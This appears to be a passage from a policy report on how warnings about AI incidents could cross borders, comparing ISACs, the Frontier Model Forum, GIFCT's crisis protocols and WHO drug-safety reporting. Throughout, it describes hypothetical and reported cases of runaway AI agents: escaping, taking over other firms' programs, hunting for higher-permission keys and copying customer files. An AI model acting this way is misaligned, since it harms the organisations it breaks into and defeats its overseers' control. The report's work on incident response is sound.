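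A government that mainly wants warnings could require developers above a certain size to register a contact and answer urgent questions about their models, without the security audits and ministerial orders that come with full designation. An on-call engineer with a phone might be enough for a smaller firm. These lighter duties would not give officials power over a developer that refused to act, but most of the delays in 2026 happened because nobody noticed an incident or nobody made the call.

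### Does the status cross borders?

Designation does create one kind of international link, between a company and the foreign governments whose residents it serves. The British duties would apply to a data-centre operator that delivered the service in the UK, wherever it was established. An American operator would therefore report directly to Ofcom, as Larkspur reports to the Irish authority. A company with customers in ten countries could end up reporting to ten governments, which would not necessarily talk to one another.

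The EU has gone furthest in connecting national alerting systems. Under NIS2, each member state has a single point of contact for cross-border matters, and a network of national crisis officials, EU-CyCLONe, coordinates the response to large incidents. Outside the EU, supervisors acting under DORA can inspect a critical supplier's premises only if the company consents and the local authority does not object.

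The British government has promised to restrict international information sharing under the Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States, so the restriction would allow sharing with 35 foreign countries. It would exclude Japan, which signed the Paris Call alongside Britain, as well as Singapore, India and China. If a British data centre reported an AI agent that was already inside the systems of a hospital in Singapore, Ofcom could not use the Bill to pass on the details. The NCSC or a diplomat could presumably still alert Singapore, but only if they had the information and knew they were free to share it.

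Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that he would seek an international agreement under which developers tell governments and the public about risks and "swiftly report incidents", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and an agreement there could reach China, India and Japan, three members that the Bill's sharing rules leave out. Burnham's outline does not specify whether a developer would report to its home government or to every government affected.

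## How do companies warn one another?

A developer can warn other companies without waiting for the governments it has to notify. Firms in banking, health care, energy and other sectors routinely exchange threat warnings through an *information sharing and analysis center* (ISAC), a member organisation for a single sector. The equivalent arrangements for AI are newer and much smaller.

### Inside the financial sector's ISAC

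In May 1998, President Bill Clinton issued a directive that encouraged the private owners of American critical infrastructure to set up such centers. Banks, insurers and other financial firms opened theirs, FS-ISAC, in 1999. It is a non-profit funded mainly by members' fees, which rise with the size of the firm. It later admitted foreign firms and now has members in about 75 countries.

Suppose the Frankfurt bank in the Larkspur example is a member. At hour 30, it learns that the agent has copied customer files to an outside server. Its warning to other banks would go roughly like this:

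1. The bank's security team fills in a form on the members' website, giving the server's address, the kind of access key the agent used and the commands it ran. The team can sign the report or submit it anonymously.
2. The ISAC's analysts check the report. The address might belong to a hosting company that also serves thousands of harmless websites, and members that blocked it would cut themselves off from all of them.
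3. The analysts strip out anything that identifies the bank. Deleting its name is not enough, because "40,000 customers" and "Frankfurt" would give it away as soon as the breach became public.
4. They put a label on the warning that limits who may see it, and send it to members.
5. Members search their own records for the address. If a bank in São Paulo finds it, the analysts know that the agent has reached a second continent.

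All this could happen within a few hours, well before the bank's report to the data protection authority is due at hour 102. No government has to approve the warning before it crosses a border.

The US Treasury, the lead federal agency for the sector, sends members notices about threats its officials have seen. It does not run the ISAC, and members decide how much of what they submit may go to officials. In September 2012, attackers began flooding the websites of large American banks with traffic. The ISAC raised its threat level to "high", and banks not yet attacked could use details from those already hit to prepare.

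### Traffic-light labels

The labels in the fourth step come from the Traffic Light Protocol, which British officials created in the early 2000s. FIRST, a worldwide association of incident-response teams, maintains it and published the current version in 2022.

| Label | Who may see the warning | Could a recipient pass it to a foreign government? |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it | No |
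| Amber+strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | No |
| Amber | The same people, plus clients who need it to protect themselves | Only if the government is such a client |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public | Arguably, if its security staff belong to that community |
| Clear | Anyone | Yes |

A recipient that wants to share a warning more widely must first get the sender's permission. If the sender was anonymous, only the ISAC's analysts might know whom to ask, and an answer may take hours at 3 a.m. The protocol is not legally binding, and members follow it mostly because a firm that leaks other people's warnings will soon stop receiving them.

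### Who contributes and who only reads

Sharing a warning takes staff time and causes a firm some embarrassment, while the benefit goes to everyone else. *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (Liu, Zafar and Au, 2014) argues that the financial sector's information-sharing center had seriously undermined its founding purpose by failing to get members to share. The argument rests on a mathematical model rather than a count of members' reports. In the model, members free-ride or stop sharing altogether when a fee buys them the same access whether or not they contribute.

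The Department of Homeland Security and companies automatically exchange technical warnings through a free government feed. According to press reports, about 190 companies and other non-federal organisations were receiving the feed in June 2018, and six were contributing to it. The department's inspector general later found that the number of warnings fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because an important federal contributor had stopped sharing them.

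An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) can be useful even if some members free-ride, because a small bank that reads its alerts without contributing any is still better protected. The system works as long as the firms that see threats first keep contributing. In AI, those firms are perhaps a dozen developers, and a channel could receive few or no warnings if two or three of them held back.

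### A center that depended on public money

The Multi-State ISAC, run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, serves American state and local governments, including small towns and school districts with no security staff. The federal government paid much of the cost for about two decades, membership was free, and more than 18,000 organisations joined. In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security cut its support by about $10 million, then let the funding agreement end in September. The center began charging fees. A sister center for election offices lost its federal funding and closed.

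FS-ISAC had no such crisis because its members could afford to pay for it. But a town's water utility may need a warning about a runaway agent as much as a large bank does, and fees would shut out some of the recipients with the weakest defences. Developers could cover the cost instead, but the center would then depend on the companies whose failures it is meant to publicise. Developers and such centers already have some contact. In September, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI to help local governments and infrastructure operators use AI to defend their networks.

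### The Frontier Model Forum

The nearest thing to an ISAC for AI developers is an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum is an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. Staff and lawyers took about a year to settle the scope and the legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members may share three kinds of information:

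- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or ways to poison training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate frontier models, and who is behind them;
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

By February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. These exchanges are useful, but they are closer to shared research than to emergency warnings.

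Outsiders know of one use of the Forum that resembles threat-sharing between banks. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies used it to detect customers who were extracting large numbers of answers from American models to train imitations. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment. The companies have a safety argument, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but they also stand to lose customers to cheaper copies.

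Companies cooperate easily when the same outsider harms them all. A developer whose own agent has escaped is in a different position, because warning its rivals means admitting a failure to those best placed to profit from it.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) separates voluntary sharing, which should be continuous and run in all directions, from formal reporting, which a defined event should trigger and which usually runs from a company to an authority. The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that companies will limit what they share if membership of a sharing group could trigger a duty to report. It also warns that reports will be premature and unreliable if their deadlines assume that the company has already found the root cause.

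These positions suit the Forum's members, the companies that would have to report. The point about deadlines is sound if a law requires a full analysis within days, but a staged report avoids the problem. OpenAI's notice about Medicare was late and still wrong, which also counts against waiting.

The brief appeared two months before the Hugging Face attack, so the agreement's first year, which it called "promising," came before any publicly known emergency of that kind. Hugging Face is not a member of the Forum, so it would not have heard about the attack through this channel even if OpenAI had shared everything with the other five companies.

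### The AI-ISAC

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for a broader center, an AI-ISAC, to share information about AI security threats among critical-infrastructure sectors. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the office of the national cyber director were to set it up.

The planned AI information-sharing center does not appear to be operating. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" between government and industry and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Nobody seems to have announced an opening since. CISA is not part of the Super Intelligence Force, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that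 the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA.

Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that the White House announced in July 2026, collects software flaws found by AI models, checks them, removes duplicates and helps distribute fixes. Participation is voluntary, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gold Eagle would suit a developer whose model had found a flaw in hospital software, but its process is not designed to handle everything the developer would need to report if the model had already exploited that flaw.

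On 4 August, more than 120 technology organisations in an Nvidia-led alliance proposed the other scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a draft under which companies would confidentially report AI incidents and near misses, promptly notify affected organisations and analyse the causes together. No single company would control the findings. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told the magazine that existing channels are a poor fit because, when a model finds and uses access it should not have, there is often no faulty software to repair and no "signature", or telltale technical trace, for others to search for.

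Krell's objection also applies to ISACs. The Frankfurt bank can share a server address for other banks to block. The more valuable warning would be that a certain kind of agent looks for keys that give it more permissions when it lacks the ones it needs to finish a job. Analysts would need to describe that behaviour clearly enough for a utility or a hospital to recognise it in its own logs.

### The October 2026 practices

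The guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October comes closer to this kind of sharing, though it does not set up a center. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the guidance's ten practices, the last three of which cover telling others about an incident. A developer should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised, including those whose systems the agent used only to reach others. In the Hugging Face attack, that would include the Modal customer whose program the agents took over. The developer should also give the victims' response teams timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with the companies that supply its models, testing and computing.

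Developers should then file any reports the law requires, including any to CISA. They may follow these with voluntary reports to specialist AI centers at NIST and the NSA. The agencies want these voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without instructions and why, rather than only on which systems it damaged. Neither agency has promised to share the reports with other developers or foreign governments.

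In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga complains that the agencies wrote for laboratories and neglected the companies that agents break into. By his count, four developers disclosed about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half of the incidents reached an outside party. He sells security services to potential victims, and he gives the agencies too little credit, since they tell developers to notify the companies affected. But he has a point about evidence, because the guidance does little to help victims collect their own logs, which are a record that the agent did not write.

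NIST plans to create a "community of interest" in which organisations can exchange lessons from AI incidents, and to study what information they need to share, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Could these networks feed an international body?

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they share | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | Financial firms in about 75 countries | Threats to members | Operating since 1999 |
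| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six American companies | Model flaws, threats, dangerous capabilities | Operating since 2025 |
| AI-ISAC | Undecided | AI security threats | Under discussion |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers, infrastructure operators, US agencies | Software flaws found by AI | Operating since 2026 |
| SAFE | Open to both open and proprietary AI | AI incidents and near misses | Draft proposal |
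| October practices | Developers and US agencies | Incidents and near misses | Voluntary guidance |

None of the AI arrangements has a known Chinese member. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, but its best-known joint effort is aimed at Chinese companies. DeepSeek, which OpenAI accuses of copying, seems very unlikely to receive or accept an invitation.

This gap is bigger than it looks, because most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. If a hospital in Rotterdam runs such a model on its own machines and the model starts deleting records, only the hospital has the logs. An ISAC for hospitals might hear about the problem within a day, but it would have no established way to tell the developer or the other users, many of whom nobody can identify. SAFE and Gold Eagle are better suited to this problem than the Forum, because SAFE would accept reports about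 open models and Gold Eagle includes American developers of them.

The three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all belong to the Forum, but the agreement covers what they learn about models. If one of them saw an unknown customer's machines attacking a power company, the information might not fit any of the three categories. Smaller hosting companies are not members. FS-ISAC has dealt with a similar gap by creating a programme for the financial sector's important suppliers, which Google Cloud joined in 2023.

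All these arrangements are voluntary, with good reason, since firms speak more freely when nothing they say can be used to enforce a rule. The Forum's solution is mandatory reports for serious incidents and voluntary sharing for the rest. But the company decides whether an incident is serious while it still knows very little about it. OpenAI's responders thought the alarm of 27 June was part of a hacking test, so under a voluntary system they would probably have told nobody.

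The last obstacle is that companies may not have permission to pass a warning on. According to the Frontier Model Forum, members may use what they learn only for nine purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models or planning their own response to incidents, and warning a government or an outside victim is not one of them. If Google learned through the Forum that a rival's agent was loose, it would apparently have to ask before alerting anyone else. The Forum is exploring how to share information with governments but has announced no arrangement. CISA has gone a little further on paper, with a voluntary playbook for exchanging information about AI security incidents that includes international partners (CISA, 2025).

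A sharing center could add a box to the form that members fill in, letting the sender authorize its analysts to pass a version without names to an international alerting body if the analysts judge that other countries are in danger. Most senders might refuse at first, particularly while no such body exists. But the analysts would know each sender's answer before an emergency and would not have to track down an anonymous sender during one.

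## What do crisis protocols for terrorist content show?

Companies that host videos and posts already send each other urgent warnings across borders when a terrorist films an attack. Firms in the sector sharing centers also exchange alerts, but these companies notify the government of the country under attack as well. Their system has run since 2019, so there is a record of what goes wrong.

### Christchurch

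On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched live and none reported it, according to Facebook's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. The first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Viewers of New Zealand shooting livestream didn't flag video, Facebook says*.

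By then people had viewed the video about 4,000 times, and a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Over the first 24 hours Facebook blocked 1.2 million copies at upload and removed another 300,000 that had already appeared, so one in five of the copies it caught had got past its filter. Users had altered many of the copies. Facebook said it had shared digital fingerprints of more than 800 visually distinct versions with other firms, according to NTD's *Facebook says no one flagged NZ mosque shooting livestream*.

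### How GIFCT's protocol works

Those firms shared the fingerprints through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded in 2017. GIFCT is now a non-profit with 39 member platforms. After Christchurch, its members wrote a procedure for responding to future attacks.

The fingerprint, or *hash*, is a number that software computes from an image or video. A company that finds an attacker's video can send the hash to a shared database without sharing the video. Other members compute hashes for what their users upload and look for matches. A hash is hard to turn back into the video and contains no information about who posted it. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the database contains about 2.4 million hashes.

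A response goes roughly as follows:

1. Members and GIFCT staff tell one another about an attack as soon as they hear of it. In 2025 they did this for 113 incidents.
2. Staff check whether the attack meets the criteria for a formal activation. Fourteen did in 2025.
3. If the attacker has produced images or video, GIFCT's Operating Board, which consists of member companies, decides whether to activate.
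4. GIFCT alerts all members, the government of the country concerned and its own Independent Advisory Committee.
5. Members add hashes of the attacker's material. Each member that finds a match decides for itself what to do, because a match does not remove anything automatically.
6. GIFCT closes the activation when members see fewer attempts to upload the material, then holds a debrief with governments and civil-society groups.

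GIFCT used to sort incidents into three levels, which it adopted in 2021 and described in *Incident Response* (2022). The highest, the Content Incident Protocol, required an ongoing attack and a video by the attacker or an accomplice that showed murder or attempted murder. The video also had to be on a member's platform, or so widely available that it would inevitably reach one. The middle level covered other material from the attacker, such as photographs or text, and the lowest covered attacks where the content was unclear or media attention was wide.

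In September 2025 GIFCT replaced its ranked levels with three unranked types. A *Perpetrator Content Incident* is for attacks that the attacker has recorded, and it allows hashes of the recording to be added to the database. A *Digital Footprint Incident* is for attackers who left a large trail online but did not film the attack. An *Incident Advisory* is for events that are still too unclear to assign to either of the other types.

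One of the first tests of the new system was a stabbing in Moscow Oblast in December 2025. GIFCT activated a Perpetrator Content Incident at 8.32 a.m. Eastern time on 16 December and closed it about 31 and a half hours later, by which time members had added 6,681 distinct items, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2025). GIFCT also alerted the Russian government directly as a routine step, even though American technology companies had founded it and relations between Washington and Moscow were poor.

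GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 28 activations between January and 10 November 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025. Ten were Perpetrator Content Incidents, in nine countries. The new incident types are broader than the old levels, which probably explains part of the rise.

### The governments' protocols

New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call in May 2019. Like the Paris Call that Macron hosted seven years later, it is a set of voluntary commitments by governments and companies. But its signatories later wrote a crisis protocol, which sets out what counts as a crisis, what each sector should do and how the sectors should communicate. Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022) calls this the first overarching protocol of its kind and says GIFCT's protocol was meant to work alongside it.

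The EU followed in October 2019 with its Crisis Protocol, also voluntary, which joined member states' authorities, the police agency Europol, GIFCT and the platforms. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and several smaller services committed to it at the start, according to EU Reporter's *Fighting #Terrorism online*. Having several protocols creates a coordination problem. Counter Terror Business' *Tabletop exercise to disrupt terrorist content online* describes a drill, run by Europol and the European Commission, that tested what happens when more than one protocol starts at once. In March 2026 ministers and companies endorsed a successor, the EU Online Crisis Response Framework, which adds early-warning alerts, according to the European Commission's *10th EU Internet Forum Ministerial Meeting* (2026).

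Two EU laws make part of this compulsory. Article 14(5) of the Terrorist Content Online Regulation requires a hosting service that becomes aware of terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life to promptly inform the police of the member state concerned. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies more broadly, to any suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety, whether it has happened, is happening or is likely to happen.

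Article 18 also covers cases where the company does not know which country is in danger, as would often happen in an AI emergency. The company must then tell the police in the EU country where it is established, or Europol, or both. The duty applies to hosting services, including cloud providers. A provider that saw an unknown program interfering with a hospital's ventilators might well suspect a crime and have to report it within the EU. If it already knew that the program was an AI agent acting by mistake, there might be no crime to suspect and no duty under this article, although the patients would be in the same danger.

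Britain is adding a counterpart. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) sets out its June decision to recommend that online services prepare their own crisis protocols and that large platforms keep a dedicated channel for the police. The measures still had to go through Parliament at that point.

### Halle and Buffalo

GIFCT first activated its protocol on 9 October 2019, two days after companies committed to the EU's. A gunman who attacked a synagogue and a kebab shop in the German city of Halle had streamed for 35 minutes on Twitch, Amazon's live-video service. About five people watched live. But Twitch automatically saved a recording, which about 2,200 people watched in the half-hour before someone flagged it, according to NDTV. Twitch then shared the video's hash with the other GIFCT members, but copies had already reached other sites.

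Twitch was much faster on 14 May 2022, when a gunman killed ten people, all of them Black, at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. It cut the stream less than two minutes after the shooting began. At most 28 people had watched any of it, but someone, probably one of them, recorded it.

| | Christchurch, 2019 | Halle, 2019 | Buffalo, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform and length of broadcast | Facebook, 17 minutes | Twitch, 35 minutes | Twitch, under 25 minutes |
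| Live viewers | Fewer than 200 | About 5 | 28 at most |
| Removal of the original | Within minutes of notice from police | About 30 minutes after the broadcast ended | Under 2 minutes after the violence began |
| Known spread | 1.5 million copies caught by Facebook in a day | About 2,200 views of Twitch's recording; copies elsewhere | Roughly 1 million related items removed by Meta; footage seen by millions |

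The shooting in Buffalo began at about 2.30 p.m. GIFCT formally activated its protocol, which opened the database, more than two hours later, at 4.52 p.m., though members were already in contact by then. Over roughly the next 26 hours, members added hashes for about 870 distinct images and videos. Five days later the Anti-Defamation League, which monitors extremism, could still find the footage on seven platforms, including Facebook and Twitter, according to HSToday.

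Part of the explanation is that many people shared links instead of files. A link to a site outside the system could get around the check because there was no file to match. Facebook told Ofcom that its services mainly spread links to copies hosted elsewhere. GIFCT had announced in 2021 that it would add hashes of such links, and of attackers' manifestos in PDF form, but neither was ready when the Buffalo attack took place.

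It is hard to tell how much the protocol helps. Ofcom compared Buffalo with a series of shootings in Memphis four months later, which the gunman had also partly streamed. GIFCT activated the same protocol both times, yet the Buffalo footage spread much further, apparently because far-right networks promoted it. Ofcom concluded that industry's response had played very little role in how far the footage spread, but elsewhere in the same report it credits the protocols with a "notable impact" since Christchurch. These claims could both be true. If the protocol had halved the spread of both videos, the Buffalo footage would still have spread much further, though nobody has shown that the protocol had that effect.

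### Complaints about the system

GIFCT's own advisory committee, which includes people from governments and civil society, has raised concerns about how the companies govern it. GIFCT's *Response to IAC Annual Report* says the structure keeps the organisation focused on its mission and that the committee's chair attends board meetings. The board has since added two elected members, but both are companies (Discord and Twitch), so companies still decide when to activate the crisis protocol. This matters less for a televised massacre, because the government concerned will usually already know about the attack. In an AI emergency, the company involved may be the only one that knows, and a board of its competitors or partners would then decide whether to tell a government.

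Outsiders also get limited information about performance. GIFCT's *Handbook on Measuring and Evaluating Incident Response Online* (2023), written by a working group that included governments and civil society, suggests tracking how long GIFCT takes to activate. GIFCT's public summary of the Moscow Oblast case gives the time of activation but not the time of the attack, so readers cannot calculate the delay. GIFCT has acknowledged that its count of distinct items does not measure how many people saw them.

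Problems at small platforms are harder to fix. BitChute, a British video site, carried copies of the Buffalo footage. Its small moderation team worked only at certain hours, and only registered users could report a video. After Ofcom intervened, BitChute tripled the team and began moderating around the clock, according to Digital TV Europe's *Ofcom receives assurances from BitChute on protection measures* (2023). GIFCT now offers applicants free help in meeting its entry requirements, which include publishing transparency reports and committing to human rights, and a record seven platforms joined in 2025. X, which was a founding member as Twitter, left the same year to concentrate on its own safety work. Any voluntary system could lose a large participant this way, even just before an emergency.

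The last complaint is that hash matching can catch lawful speech, because a journalist's clip and a supporter's clip of the same attack can produce the same hash. GIFCT's main reply is that each platform reviews a match under its own rules. That is a safeguard if a person does the reviewing, but a platform could also choose to delete every match, and errors in the database would then spread to every member that did so. Members have given feedback on only about 2 per cent of the hashes, although most of that feedback agreed with the labels. About three-quarters of the labels for types of behaviour are for glorifying terrorist acts, which takes more judgement to identify than a filmed murder.

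### What an AI alert system could copy

The two-stage approach would carry over well to AI incidents. GIFCT's members discussed 113 incidents in 2025 without having to decide whether each was an emergency, and formally activated the protocol only for the 14 that met the criteria. OpenAI's responders could have used the informal stage on 27 June, when they had an alarm and a plausible innocent explanation for it. They would still have needed some reason to mention it. GIFCT's members hear about most attacks from the news, but nobody outside OpenAI had noticed this incident.

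The old four-part test for the highest level is also worth copying, because staff could apply it to what they saw without first working out the attacker's motive. An AI version might ask whether an agent is acting on systems its operator has no permission to use, whether it is still running, and whether it can reach other organisations. A developer could often answer these questions within an hour, long before it understood the cause.

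GIFCT's practice of telling the affected government directly is the most useful precedent for a cross-border channel, but AI developers would find this harder than GIFCT did in the Moscow Oblast case. The Russian authorities were dealing with a stabbing on their own territory, and the alert concerned copies of a video that was already public. No GIFCT member had to admit that its own product had caused the harm. A developer warning a foreign government about its own agent would have to admit this, and perhaps also reveal details of a weakness that others could exploit.

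Article 18's default recipient, a closing rule and a compulsory debrief would all be simple to adopt for AI emergency channels. With the closing rule and debrief, the companies and governments that received the first alert would at least learn how the incident ended.

The hash database is much harder to apply to AI emergencies. Hashes let a company warn its competitors about material without handing it over, and the competitors' computers can search for it without anyone having to interpret the warning. This would work in some AI emergencies. If someone stole a model's weights, the developer could circulate a hash of the file, and cloud providers could look for it in storage they are allowed to inspect. They could trace a malicious software package uploaded by an agent in the same way. But retraining the stolen model even slightly would change the file's hash, and a runaway agent may leave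 different files each time.

The response to an AI alert would also differ. Every platform can delete its own copy of a video, so alerting 39 members at once lets all of them help. But usually only the developer or the cloud provider can stop an AI agent. Most other recipients could only search their logs, block an address or withdraw a password, and to do that they would need a description of what the agent does.

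GIFCT has also had to work with descriptions. Eighteen of its 28 activations in 2026 were Digital Footprint Incidents or Incident Advisories, in which members exchange research, context and briefings instead of hashes of an attacker's video. These are the closest existing model for an alert about a runaway agent, although GIFCT has not published figures on what members found as a result. Google, Meta, Microsoft and, since 2025, Anthropic are already members, but under the present criteria they could use the framework for an AI agent only if a terrorist or violent extremist were behind it.

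## What does the reporting of drug side effects to the WHO show?

GIFCT activated its framework 28 times in just over ten months of 2026. The European database of suspected drug side effects receives that many reports about every eight minutes, mostly from drug companies. Reports of reactions in Europe then go to VigiBase, a global database that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs for the World Health Organization (WHO).

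The WHO's programme dates from 1968. *Birth defects reporting and the use of dydrogesterone* traces it to the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative sold in dozens of countries caused severe birth defects. The programme therefore has more than half a century of experience in getting company reports to an international body. Companies send the reports to regulators, who pass them on.

### From Porto to Uppsala

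Suppose a woman in Porto starts a new migraine drug and two weeks later is in hospital with an inflamed liver. Her husband calls the manufacturer's Portuguese office on the number in the leaflet. The company may not refuse his report just because he is not a doctor. Under *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), it has 15 days from learning of a serious reaction to report it, or 90 days if the reaction is not serious and happened in the EU.

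The report goes to EudraVigilance, the database that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) operates for the whole EU, which sends a copy to the Portuguese regulator. The law requires EMA to make European reports "promptly available" to the WHO, and EMA also forwards a copy to Uppsala, as its *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO* explains. If the woman's doctor had told the Portuguese regulator instead, the regulator would have had the same 15 days to enter the report, and the company would have found it in the database.

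In most other countries, patients, doctors and companies report to a national centre, which reviews the reports and sends them to Uppsala.

The directive also covers serious reactions outside the EU. If a patient in Brazil falls ill in the same way, the company must report that case to EudraVigilance within 15 days too. European regulators therefore don't have to wait for the Brazilian government or the WHO to tell them. In 2025, 64 per cent of the reports on medicines already on sale came from outside the European Economic Area, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Reports thus cross borders fastest through the company's duty to report to each regulator in whose market it sells. VigiBase adds a view across all countries, including those where a particular company sells nothing.

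### One form for every country

The Porto report can travel this far because everyone uses much the same form. E2B is an electronic format agreed through the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and the industry. It has a numbered field for each fact, such as the patient's sex, the date of the reaction, the suspected drug and the date the sender last received information. Reactions are coded from a shared medical dictionary, MedDRA, so the Portuguese and Japanese words for jaundice get the same code.

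The format also lets a company send an incomplete first report and add to it later under the same case. At the end of 2025, EudraVigilance held 31.3 million reports on 17.9 million cases.

Even so, EudraVigilance uses the third revision of E2B, while VigiBase stores its reports according to the second. In January 2026, VigiBase held 44 million reports from more than 160 countries, according to *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026).

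### How analysts find a signal

A single report proves little. The woman in Porto, for example, might have caught hepatitis. Analysts look for a *signal*, which is information that suggests a medicine may be causing a reaction and that deserves investigation. One standard method is to check whether the drug and the reaction appear together in reports more often than chance would predict.

Suppose a database holds 40 million reports, of which 20,000 mention the migraine drug and 3,000 mention this kind of liver inflammation. If the two were unrelated, the expected number of reports mentioning both would be 20,000 × 3,000 ÷ 40,000,000, or 1.5. The database actually contains 12. The *information component* (IC) compares the two numbers:

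IC = log2((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5))

Here the IC is log2(12.5 / 2), or about 2.6. An IC of 0 would mean the pair appears as often as expected, and each additional point means a doubling, so this pair appears about six times as often as expected.

*Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery* (Norén, Hopstadius and Bate, 2011) sets out the method. The halves added to the observed and expected counts keep very small counts from producing extreme ratios. Without them, one report when only 0.01 were expected would look like a hundredfold excess. Analysts also calculate a lower bound, using a formula given in *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors*, and usually investigate further only if it is above zero.

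| Reports observed | Reports expected | IC | Lower bound | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.5 | 2.64 | 1.67 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.81 | −1.26 | No |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.29 | −0.30 | No |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.56 | −2.23 | No |

The last two rows matter most for AI emergencies. Under this rule, fewer than three reports cannot raise a flag, however unusual they are, because the lower bound stays below zero even if the expected number is zero.

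Flagged signals still have to be investigated. In 2025, EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail and closed about three-quarters of them. They sent 33 to the EU's drug-safety committee, which also took up 27 from national regulators. Of those 60 signals, 26 led to new wording in the product information and 21 were still open at the end of the year. The findings ranged from a vaccine causing hospitalizations among elderly people to a cancer drug causing eyelash growth.

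### Where the chain leaks

Most side effects go unreported. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found a median under-reporting rate of 94 per cent. At that rate, the 12 reports in the example would represent about 200 patients. Severe reactions are under-reported too. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4 per cent of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, had reached the national monitoring programme. In a survey described in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 50 of 132 health professionals said they had not always reported a reaction even when they suspected a drug had caused it.

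The signal formula still works fairly well despite under-reporting, because it compares shares of reports. If doctors fail to report 94 per cent of side effects for every drug, the proportions stay roughly the same and the signal takes longer to appear. The formula works badly when one drug gets unusual attention, for example after a television documentary. An emergency line cannot tolerate under-reporting in the same way, because the missing report may be the only one.

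Duplicates cause the opposite error. The company, the hospital and a journal author may all report the case of the same woman in Porto. If the 12 reports described three patients, each reported four times, the lower bound would fall from 1.67 to −1.26 and there would be no signal (second row of the table). Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, started with 42.4 million VigiBase reports and had 39.5 million left after removing duplicates.

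Software that removes duplicate reports also makes mistakes. Barrett and colleagues, who work at the Uppsala centre, compared the centre's established method with a new one. For one African country, the old method would have deleted 30 per cent of the reports as suspected duplicates. A doctor checked 15 of the pairs it flagged there and found no true duplicates. The old method assumed that drugs and reactions are as common in each country as in the world as a whole, so it flagged reports that merely fit ordinary local patterns. The new method would have deleted about 1.5 per cent of that country's reports, but only 54 of 100 pairs of drug reports it flagged across the whole database were real duplicates.

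National authorities pass on reports more slowly than companies do. In 2025 companies submitted about 97 per cent of their serious reports to EudraVigilance on time, against 86 per cent for national authorities. These figures leave out reports that were never filed. Outside the EU, passing reports to the WHO depends on each national centre's staff and equipment. *Sharing pharmacovigilance data in the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*, an undated fact sheet from Uppsala Monitoring Centre, still lists mailing a CD as one way for national centres to submit reports. Excluding COVID-19 vaccines, the WHO's African region supplies 1.6 per cent of the reports in VigiBase, and its South-East Asian region, which includes India, supplies 4.1 per cent.

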